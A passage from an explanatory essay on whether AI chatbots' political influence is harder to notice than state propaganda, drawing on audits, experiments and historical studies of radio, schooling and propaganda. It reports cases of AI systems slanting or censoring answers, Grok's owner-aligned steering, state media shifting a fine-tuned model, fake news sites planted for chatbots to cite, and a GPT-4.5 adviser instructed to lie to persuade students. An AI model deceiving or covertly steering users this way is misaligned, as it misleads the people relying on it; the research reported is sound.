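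The shift is more of a warning than a danger for now, at less than a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. All users seem to share a much larger lean. On a set of news questions asked before and after the vote, the AI judges placed the average answer about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side both times. This is uncertain evidence of bias, because an accurate report of bad news for the government can favour the opposition, and the judges may have a slant of their own. But if even part of the lean is real, a user cannot find it by comparing answers with another ChatGPT user.

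### Do chatbots leave voters better informed?

People learn from chatbots as well as being exposed to their slant. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this learning in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026). From a survey of 2,499 people, they estimated that about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent.

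This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots make voters believe falsehoods. Search engines are also a sensible standard of comparison, because people who give up their assistant will mostly go back to one, and search engines have flaws too. But a test of true and false statements can't detect slant. Someone who reads how much a tax would raise, but not who would pay it, can still answer the question about revenue correctly.

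The informational benefit also varies between models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI persuaders were more accurate on average than human persuaders, while others were far less accurate, and that participants could hardly tell the difference.

### Leaving over a fault one has not noticed

Competition protects users mainly through the threat of *exit*, which means leaving one source for another or for none. The threat works only if a user notices a fault, blames the assistant for it and finds a rival without the same fault.

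Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant, and half of those who notice a problem leave. If the assistant starts writing broken formulas, perhaps 900 people notice and the company loses 450 customers. If it starts slanting its explanations of taxes, perhaps 50 notice and the company loses 25. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this is likely. If so, competition will improve the formulas much faster than the political answers.

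Defenders of the market reasonably reply that not every user needs to notice the influence. Most people never test the brakes before they buy a car, because a few specialists do it for them and publish the results. Journalists and researchers can do the same for chatbots. After several AI tools repeated an allegation about a Texas Senate candidate, fact-checkers debunked it, and the tools began citing the fact-checkers.

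This protection works best against false statements that every user sees. If an assistant personalises its answers, a journalist who tests it from her own account may get different answers from her readers. The Princeton audits could measure such differences, but they covered only one assistant in five states.

A suspicious user can also ask a rival assistant the same question, but how much this helps depends on whether the two assistants tend to omit the same things. Suppose each leaves out who pays the tax in 30% of its answers. If their omissions are unrelated, both will leave it out only 9% of the time, and the user will usually find the missing point. If they always omit it together, both will leave it out 30% of the time, and the second answer will only make the user more confident in the first.

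Real assistants probably fall between these cases. Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated the same false allegation about the Texas candidate. But ChatGPT recommended candidates about twice as often as Claude in the Yale study, so companies do make different choices about politics. Comparing assistants is worth doing, but agreement between two of them is limited evidence because both can repeat the same error.

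*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that a rival AI may never be in a position to catch a lie. An assistant cannot correct an answer it has not seen, and it usually sees a rival's answer only if a user has become suspicious enough to paste it in. The essay also points out that having two AIs argue in front of a person helps only as far as such debate helps people find the truth, and it is uncertain whether it does.

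People may not use an alternative even when they are given one. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an 18-month experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free software for getting round China's internet censorship. About half of those students never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on foreign news sites.

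Chen and Yang also temporarily paid some students for correct answers to quiz questions about stories on an uncensored news site. These students kept reading such news after the payments stopped. They knew more about events that the censors had hidden, and became more critical of the government. Their earlier lack of interest could therefore be changed, and they seem to have underestimated what they were missing until they had seen some of it.

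Opening a second chatbot is easier than getting round a national firewall and carries none of the political risk, so American users might seek out other sources more readily. But the Beijing students had a stronger reason to look, because censorship was no secret to them, while a satisfied user of an assistant may not suspect any influence. The experiment also offers some evidence on whether a few watchful people can protect the rest. Students who had read the uncensored news passed some of what they learned on to their roommates, but not much.

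## The view that the two cases differ less than they seem

The man in the canteen and the woman with the spreadsheet contrast clearly because they are extreme cases. Plenty of state propaganda came from senders the audience did not recognise, or in films and magazines that people sought out. Many users of AI assistants never chose one, and governments, owners and political campaigns have all influenced what assistants tell people. On this view, whether a message was chosen or imposed matters less than who shaped it and whether its audience could tell.

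Some users start using an assistant before it could have earned their trust, which is a problem for the view that earned trust makes influence harder to notice. Competition between assistants also protects users less if rival models were trained on the same state newspapers.

### Assistants that arrive by default

Someone who types a candidate's name into Google may get an AI summary above the links without having asked for one. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew finding that 79% of Americans under 30 see such summaries at least occasionally, and that about half find them somewhat trustworthy. The article's author used to moderate focus groups, where voters often boasted of doing their own research. Usually they had only glanced at ten links, often without clicking on any. If a summary answers their question, they have even less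 reason to click.

At work, the employer often decides which AI assistant people use. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Word and Excel, so an employee may encounter it in a program she has to use for her job. Similarly, a council may use a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about public services.

Governments have also begun supplying assistants to schools. In February 2025, OpenAI and Estonia's government announced that secondary-school pupils would get ChatGPT Edu, starting with the 10th and 11th years that September. The pupils still ask their own questions, and the government doesn't write the answers. But the state has chosen their assistant, and a government with worse intentions could make the same arrangement with a company more willing to follow its instructions.

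None of this is as confining as the canteen. A searcher can scroll past the summary, and a pupil can open a different chatbot on her phone, but avoiding the assistant takes effort.

### What the company wants from an answer

Users who know that a company wants their business still know little about why its AI answered a question on taxes as it did. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, invited comments on a proposal to treat hidden ideological steering of AI answers as deception. *The Hidden Agenda*, a commentary on the proposal, lists the motives the FTC has in mind. A company might act on its own convictions, comply with a state's anti-discrimination law or give in to public pressure, or its employees might pursue their own agenda. These motives can bias answers in opposite directions, which makes steering even harder to correct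 for.

SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* reports the FTC's assertion that customers reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. That fits poorly with the low trust in chatbots that AP-NORC found. But distrusting chatbots in general is less useful than knowing the motive behind a particular answer.

Under the proposal, a company could steer its AI's answers if it told users it was doing so. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice would have to make clear that the system isn't designed to give the best possible answer. Such a notice would alert users to the influence, much as the announcer alerted listeners by naming the minister before his speech.

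But the FTC is part of a government with political aims. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A company that fears an investigation might change its AI's answers to suit whoever runs the FTC, and users would be no more likely to notice that than any other change.

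Some chatbots are openly slanted. Arya, a chatbot from the far-right platform Gab, describes itself as a right-wing Christian nationalist model, according to a New York Times report relayed by Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. Like the factory worker, its users know what the sender wants, although most of them presumably want it too.

### State media in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Anyone who can fill the web with text on a subject therefore has some influence over what models write about it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence for China in several steps.

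They began with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training AI models. About 3.1 million documents matched, only 1.64% of the total but roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

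Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked only those sites would miss most of the material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a more thorough attempt, in which the model's developers filtered Russian text by topic as well as by source because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights. This may well produce a fairer model, but the developers must decide which topics to filter, and few users will learn which ones they chose.

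To test whether state media in a dataset changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a model whose inner workings are public, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 articles it called China a democratic one. Other state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect, which suggests that the scripts themselves mattered.

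Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the researchers tested those models by comparing their answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants judged which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the questions had nothing to do with China.

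The pattern extends beyond China. Researchers compared 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, commercial models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the comparison on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

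Each of these results has other possible explanations, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has a commercial model trained without state media for comparison. Together, the results still make a strong case that some state influence reaches these models, even if no government has yet tried to achieve this.

A bilingual user could notice the difference by asking the same question in both languages, but someone who reads only Turkmen or Vietnamese gets one fluent answer that doesn't name a government source. The woman asking in English about an American tax is probably much less exposed, since the effect is strongest in the language of the state media.

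### Content rules set by law

Governments can also give the companies orders. China's 2023 interim measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. Companies must submit services that could influence public opinion for a security assessment before releasing them.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

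Chinese training data cannot explain the whole gap. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin made a much bigger difference than the language. The gap also narrowed on less sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. The law is the most natural explanation for the refusals, but the study cannot prove that it caused them.

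Separating such causes is difficult in general. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures vary with both the language of the question and the region where the model was made. The region affects both the training data and the moderation rules.

Users can easily notice a refusal, and in China they can often guess the reason. Some other answers are harder to recognize as misleading. A Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Anyone who knows who Liu was will recognize the error, but they had little need to ask. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a clean space. Pan and Xu point out that such answers do the most harm to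 people who ask because they lack the background.

Even when a model refuses to answer, the user may not see why. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A tourist would more likely suspect a technical fault than a political reason. If a foreign company builds its own app on a Chinese model, its customers may not know that Chinese rules can affect the answers they get.

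### Instructions from the owner

An owner can change a model's answers without retraining it. Most chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of instructions that the company adds to each conversation and that users normally don't see.

On 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide", a claim about violence against white people in South Africa, in unrelated conversations. A baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got a reply on this subject, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.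 xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

Two months later, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison tested this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and on his first attempt it searched Musk's posts for the answer (*Grok*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI changed the prompt and explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with the company or with Musk. If this explanation is right, an owner's opinions can affect answers without anyone ordering it, and reading the published prompt would not have given users much warning.

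Both incidents were easy to notice because they were clumsy. An instruction to slant answers about taxes without saying anything false would be much harder to spot.

### Web pages written for chatbots to cite

People outside an AI company can influence its chatbot's answers by publishing web pages, because chatbots often search the web before they reply. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes 37 websites that promoted candidates in the November midterms, nearly all Democrats. Ten posed as local news outlets. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress in Michigan.

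All 37 sites went up on 15 September, and somebody registered 36 of them within eight minutes. The sites explicitly allowed AI companies' software to copy their pages, which many real newspapers block. Many of the articles were written as questions and answers, a format chatbots tend to draw on more than others. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign arm denied involvement.

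NPR then asked ChatGPT 37 questions about the candidates, and 19 of the answers cited the network. When reporters asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him at the top with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. It also cited the network for all five city council candidates whom NPR asked about separately. Few reporters cover city councils, so chatbots have few other sources to draw on. Google's Gemini did not cite the network at all, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. NPR asked each question only once, so the exact numbers could easily have been different.

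Gemini was less careful in another test. NewsGuard analysts asked seven chatbots about subjects that 12 partisan sites posing as local news had recently covered. They published the results in Politico's magazine in September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main figures. Of the 168 answers, 48% cited such a site. The rate was 42% for Gemini and ranged from 29% for Grok to 71% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan.

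The questions came from the sites' own coverage, so chatbots probably cite such sites less often when voters ask about other things. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) also notes that NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. These points less easily explain the near absence of warnings, since about 80 answers cited a partisan site.

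Ordinary campaigns also compete for these citations, and they can lose. A Campaigns & Elections article describes a test from the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, in which the writer's team asked Google's AI what the Republican Jack Ciattarelli would do about healthcare. The answer cited none of his pages. Its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed his opponent. His policies were on his website, but in a form that AI systems struggle to read.

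Of these kinds of influence, this one gives users the most evidence to check because, unlike an undisclosed advert inside a chatbot, a cited page comes with a link. A voter who opened the Kalamazoo Beacon and looked around would find 16 stories about one man. But the name sounds like that of an ordinary local newspaper, so she would have little reason to click.

### Who noticed

One could reply that the influence cannot be that well hidden, because people discovered these cases. Ordinary users did catch Grok twice. A reply about South Africa to a question about baseball is easy to notice, and Grok 4's search for Musk's posts appeared on the screen.

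It took specialists to uncover most of the quieter influence. A digital security firm, VisionHeight, identified the 37 websites as one group and helped gather the registration data that linked them. Waight and colleagues had to compare millions of documents, and Pan and Xu ran thousands of conversations. An ordinary user sees one answer at a time and has no reason to do any of this.

Known cases are also a poor guide to how much influence goes unnoticed, because they are the ones somebody found. Researchers and reporters tend to look where they already expect trouble, such as Chinese politics or an American election, and have less reason to test an AI office assistant's answers about pensions.

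Discovery can also come too late. NPR published its report on 30 October, 45 days after the websites went up and four days before the election. Its readers could then be more careful, and OpenAI could stop ChatGPT from citing the sites. But a voter in Kalamazoo might have asked ChatGPT about affordability two weeks earlier and already mailed her ballot. She would have learned about the Beacon only if she saw the story.

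## How far audiences saw through state propaganda

The factory worker knows who is speaking, but this protects him only if it leads him to discount the message and the discount lasts. Psychologists began testing this in the laboratory soon after the Second World War. Economists have since estimated how Nazi radio and schools affected audiences who knew who ran them.

### A discount that faded within a month

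Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students read the submarine article credited at the end to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, while others read the same article credited to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which only 1% trusted. The students gave their opinions five days before the reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again right after it and four weeks later.

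| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the students got right after reading, out of 4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Net share of opinions that had moved towards the article, right after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| The same share four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Distrust did not stop the students learning what an article said. It stopped many of them accepting it, but only for a while.

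After four weeks, 55% of the students who had disagreed with an article from a distrusted source could still name the source. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students remembered the source but stopped connecting it with the argument, so a student thinking about submarines could recall the argument without thinking of Pravda. Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding people who had spoken, and people again gave less weight to what a distrusted speaker had said.

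That is fairly good news for the factory worker, who hears the minister's name again before every speech. Hovland and Weiss also expected the source's effect not to fade when people cannot think about an issue without thinking of the source. If the minister claims that the government is doing well, the worker can hardly consider the claim without remembering who made it. He is more vulnerable if the speech includes a figure for steel production, which he may repeat a month later without remembering where he heard it.

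The four-week result rests on only 61 students, and later experiments found less dramatic changes. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 data sets on the "sleeper effect", a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. On average, agreement with messages from distrusted sources rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first measurement and the later one. Agreement rose just as much among people who had read no message, so the message probably did not cause the rise. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 to 0.23 standard deviations, and this fall accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between the two kinds of source.

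Kumkale and Albarracín did find a real delayed rise in persuasion under narrower conditions. People had to learn about the source after the message, and they needed a reason or a chance to think about the message, such as being directly affected by it or reading it more than once. Readers who know from the start that a source is unreliable may not bother with its arguments, while those who find out afterwards have already taken the arguments in and must then discount them.

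Suppose an article moves its readers 10 points towards its view, and learning that a lobbyist wrote it moves them 10 points back. If half of the first effect remains after a month but only a tenth of the second does, the readers end up 4 points closer to the lobbyist's view than they began. The numbers are invented, but this mechanism best fits the experiments.

A man who hears a state broadcast in a canteen learns the source before the message, because the announcer names the minister first. That makes the message easier for him to judge than it is for a voter who reads a chatbot's summary of a candidate's plans and learns two weeks later that the summary drew on a website posing as a local newspaper.

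In the experiments that Kumkale and Albarracín combined, messages without a named source persuaded people about as well as messages from trusted sources. The researchers presume that people took the unnamed sources to be credible. If so, a propagandist can get most of the benefit of a trusted name by not naming the source.

Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) found in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* that weak messages from credible sources could become more persuasive over time, which they attribute to people attending to the source instead of the arguments. A user who notices that her assistant's argument for a tax is weak may later remember only that a source she trusts supported it.

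### German radio before and after 1933

Germans lived with political radio for years, whereas the students in New Haven had no such prolonged exposure to Pravda. Control of German radio also changed hands in a way that lets researchers estimate its effect.

For most of the 1920s, German radio stations carried concerts, plays, sport and weather, and from 1926 a regulation banned political content. In 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, began to broadcast pro-government political talks while keeping the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. He spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

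*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals, allowing for differences in population, religion, occupations and earlier voting. In 1928, before the broadcasts turned political, reception made no difference to the Nazi vote. After that, better reception raised or lowered the Nazi vote depending on who controlled the stations.

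| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled political radio | The Weimar government | The Nazis |
| Nazi share of the vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated Nazi share without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |
| Share of the audience that the broadcasts persuaded | 36.8% | 9.8% |

The last row assumes four voters listened to each subscribed radio. The democrats had more time, and it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. The Nazis were also aiming mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. The results therefore don't mean that the democrats were better propagandists.

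Listeners in both campaigns could tell that the government was speaking in its own interest, but large numbers still changed their votes. So knowing the sender's interest does little to protect people from persuasion, at least when they are undecided.

Radio was also less clearly imposed than the canteen example suggests. A subscription cost two marks a month, about as much as a newspaper, and Adena and colleagues note that people decided whether to listen mainly for the sport, entertainment and culture. They brought radios into their homes because they found them useful, and later heard politics on them. The woman with the spreadsheet is in a similar position, except that she asks about politics herself.

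### Where the broadcasts backfired

Once the Nazis had full control, election results no longer reflected what people thought. Adena and colleagues instead used the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, when deportations still depended largely on denunciations by neighbours, and the number of antisemitic letters residents sent to the Nazi newspaper Der Stürmer. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

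These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. During the fourteenth-century Black Death, people in many German cities blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them, while other cities with Jewish residents had no pogrom. Economists use this difference as a sign of how deep local antisemitism went. In the cities that had pogroms, Nazi radio had 2.6 to 3.8 times its average effect. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger radio signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

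Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from people changing their minds, in one direction or the other. Broadcasts that persuaded nobody and only told antisemites they could now act without fear of punishment would explain the increases but not the decreases, because learning that denunciation is safe gives nobody a reason to denounce less. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who heard claims they knew to be false came to think worse of the regime, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

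A pogrom in 1349 is only indirect evidence of what people believed in 1937, and stations did not place their transmitters at random. The researchers also found no clear effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, though party officials organised most of that violence. Still, the split is hard to explain unless listeners did respond differently.

Everyone who tuned in knew who controlled the stations, so knowledge of the sender cannot explain why some cities resisted and others did not. The cities differed in what people already believed about Jews. In the terms of Sperber and his colleagues, checking the content protected listeners more than checking the speaker did. Where the content agreed with local prejudice, knowing that it came from Goebbels's ministry did not protect them.

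### What children learned at school

Adults in 1933 had at least lived under another government, but their children met antisemitism in class, in the Hitler Youth, on the radio, in print and in films (Voth 2015, *Brainwashing for the long run*). To find out how much of this antisemitism lasted, Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used representative surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than 50 years after the regime fell. One question was whether Jews were trying to exploit their victim status for financial gain (quoted in Voigtländer and Voth, *Taught to hate*).

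Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Old age does not easily explain this, since the people born earlier were even older. Decades in a democracy that had a free press and taught the opposite had not undone what these people learned as children.

Voigtländer and Voth think that schooling probably did more of this than radio or cinema. There are three likely reasons. School was compulsory, so the state didn't have to attract an audience. Children had few earlier beliefs for a lesson to contradict. And their teacher had also taught them to read and add, and was right about nearly everything they could check. Nobody has separated these causes, but the last is closer to the worry about AI assistants than anything on the radio was.

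As with radio, existing prejudice made a large difference. Voigtländer and Voth found the greatest increases among people born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. In those districts, the views children heard at home and at school could reinforce each other.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Some state propaganda is so crude that it seems unlikely to convince anyone. The political scientist Haifeng Huang offers an explanation in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). His argument runs roughly as follows:

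1. Filling every newspaper, classroom and billboard with one message takes money, staff and obedience.
2. A strong government can afford this, while a weak one would struggle.
3. Citizens who see the message everywhere therefore learn that the government is strong, even if they think the message is nonsense.
4. Believing that protest would fail, they stay quiet.

Huang surveyed Chinese university students, who must take political education courses. Students who knew the official messages better were no more satisfied with the political system, but they thought the government was better able to keep order and were less willing to take part in dissent. The survey cannot rule out that obedient students paid more attention in class.

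His later paper, *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), avoids that problem by using an experiment. Chinese participants who saw heavy-handed propaganda had a lower opinion of the regime afterward, but they were also less willing to protest. That reluctance helps the government in the short run, but the loss of goodwill may do it more harm later.

Seeing through this kind of propaganda doesn't protect people, because it works even if they don't believe it. They do have to know that it comes from the state, since a billboard that hid its connection with the state wouldn't show how strong the state is. Hidden slant in an assistant's answers can't intimidate anyone in this way, so on this one point the citizen facing the billboard is worse off than the woman with the spreadsheet.

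### When the sender was hidden, familiar or welcome

States have also worked hard to hide their involvement. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, which began with a meeting of anti-communist intellectuals in West Berlin in 1950, organised conferences and concerts and supported magazines in several countries. The best known was Encounter, a London monthly that published many of the leading writers of the day. America's Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly paid for much of this through foundations. After press reports exposed the funding in 1966 and 1967, the poet Stephen Spender, one of Encounter's founding editors, resigned and said he had not known about it.

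Readers could see that *Encounter* opposed communism, but not that the CIA funded it and had an interest in which criticisms of America it printed. In 1958 the magazine rejected a scathing essay on American life by Dwight Macdonald, who had recently worked for the magazine. Historians disagree about how much the CIA's money shaped such decisions. Frances Stonor Saunders, in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999), stresses the agency's control. Hugh Wilford, in *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008), gives more weight to the intellectuals, who often took the money and pursued their own aims.

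Nobody measured whether Encounter persuaded more people than an openly American magazine would have. The experiments with unnamed sources suggest it would have had an advantage, and the CIA evidently thought so too. Readers also learned who had paid for the articles years after reading them, which left them worse off than if they had known beforehand.

The Soviet Communist Party openly spread its messages through people its audience knew. In *Public Opinion in Soviet Russia* (1950), the sociologist Alex Inkeles describes the party's agitators in factories and on farms. They were usually ordinary workers who read newspapers aloud during breaks, explained party policy and answered questions. The party wanted them to be good at their jobs, so that colleagues would respect them, and to pass complaints upwards. Inkeles saw that these roles could conflict, since colleagues would start to see an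 agitator who kept demanding higher output as one of the bosses.

He drew largely on Soviet publications, which are better evidence of what the party wanted than of what workers thought. Later interviews with Soviet refugees give some evidence of popular opinion. In *The Soviet Citizen* (1959), Inkeles and Raymond Bauer report that many refugees distrusted the official press and relied on word of mouth. Yet many of the same people still favoured free health care and state ownership of heavy industry, despite having strong reasons to dislike the regime. They could reject the regime and still support some of its policies, though they may have reached these views from experience rather than propaganda.

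Jacques Ellul, a French social theorist, goes further in *Propaganda* (1962) and argues that people want propaganda. In his account, modern citizens feel they should have opinions on wars, budgets and treaties that they have no time to study. The news gives them too many disconnected facts, which makes them anxious. Propaganda provides an explanation that connects the facts, along with opinions to hold about them. Ellul thought educated people were especially vulnerable because they take in more second-hand information, feel obliged to have a view on everything and believe they can judge for themselves.

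Ellul offers little systematic evidence, and he counts so much as propaganda, including films and advertising that spread a way of life, that it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. But the need he describes, for someone to make sense of events, is real and existed long before chatbots. In the 1930s, millions of Americans chose to spend part of their Sunday listening to Father Coughlin's radio sermons. The woman who asks her assistant to explain a tax has the same need. She also gets a conversation, which Ellul thought incompatible with propaganda. He believed that propaganda had to address people as a mass and stopped where real dialogue began, but an assistant can hold a separate dialogue with each of a million people.

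Choosing a source does not guarantee a critical audience either. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and did, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller's *Opium for the Masses* (2009) used surveys of young East Germans from the late 1980s to test whether watching Western television made people more critical of their government. Those who watched it because they could receive it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with the regime, even though they could compare the government's claims with Western news every evening.

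People in a dictatorship may hesitate to answer honestly, but applications to leave the country followed a similar regional pattern. Kern and Hainmueller attribute the result to entertainment, which was most of what people watched and made life under the regime more bearable. The students in Beijing who became more critical after getting around censorship had been reading news, which researchers had at first paid them to do.

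West German broadcasters did not intend to make East Germans content with their government, and an East German enjoying a West German crime series had no attempt at persuasion to notice. Watching it could still change her attitude to her government.

### What knowing the sender was worth

Knowing who was behind state propaganda helped audiences most when they had some reason to doubt the message. A listener who hears a minister say something she knows to be false can trust him less next time. She may lose this advantage if a chatbot passes on the same falsehood from an unfamiliar website, because she can reject the claim without knowing whom to blame.

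Knowing the source protected people much less when the message suited them. Antisemites knew who was speaking and welcomed the message. The Princeton audit suggests that an assistant's slant may often lean slightly towards what the user already thinks. If so, labelling the source more clearly would not help the user much, and the factory worker would have been nearly as unprotected against a minister who shared his opinions.

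The contrast should be sharpest on questions that people cannot judge for themselves. In the Yale experiment, anyone could judge the forecast about cinemas, and a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. On atomic submarines, a net 36% of students moved towards the article's position when it was attributed to Oppenheimer, compared with a net 0% when it was attributed to Pravda. These groups had only 25 and 36 students, and a month later the gap had shrunk to about 6 points. But a new tax is more like the submarine question than the cinema forecast. The factory worker would hear about the tax from somebody he has learned to doubt, while the woman would hear about it from the assistant that fixed her spreadsheet.

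## Whether a good track record makes people rely on an assistant

The view that usefulness hides influence begins with the premise that people come to trust an assistant because it keeps being right. Researchers can test this by giving people an adviser and controlling how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did so in four experiments. The first went as follows:

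1. A student answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It goes down.)
2. The student then discussed four of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor". This was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the company has since withdrawn. Its instructions were to argue for a particular answer and to lie if that helped.
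3. Depending on the student's group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all four conversations, in two of them or in none.
4. After each conversation the student answered again and then saw the correct answer.
5. The fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence. This time the adviser always disagreed with the student, and it was right about half the time.

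The 123 students were psychology undergraduates at one American university. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them adopted the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, because their initial answers were close to guesses.

The adviser's record did matter, but seeing four of its errors gave students only limited protection. By the fourth conversation, which was about a question they felt sure of, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded only 35% of the students who disagreed with it. When the next question was one they were unsure about, most of them went back to taking its advice.

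### When nobody reveals the answer

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students but left out the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference. The adviser persuaded 90% of students when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time and 89% when it had always been wrong.

A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students, chosen at random, saw the correct answers along the way. Some students had no conversation and got only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving a reason.

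| Who took the advice at the end | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students who saw the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students who did not | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students who saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students who did not | 38% | 48% |
| Confident students, one-line message, saw the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
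| Confident students, one-line message, did not | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The pattern in the rest of the table is clear, and it held with both confident and unsure students. People adjusted to the adviser's record when they learned it from a source outside the conversation.

Even students who never saw the correct answers noticed some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, they adopted 81% of the true answers they had disagreed with, but only 48% of the false ones. Although they rejected many false answers, they trusted the adviser no less at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Someone reading about a tax might similarly reject one doubtful sentence and accept the rest of the explanation.

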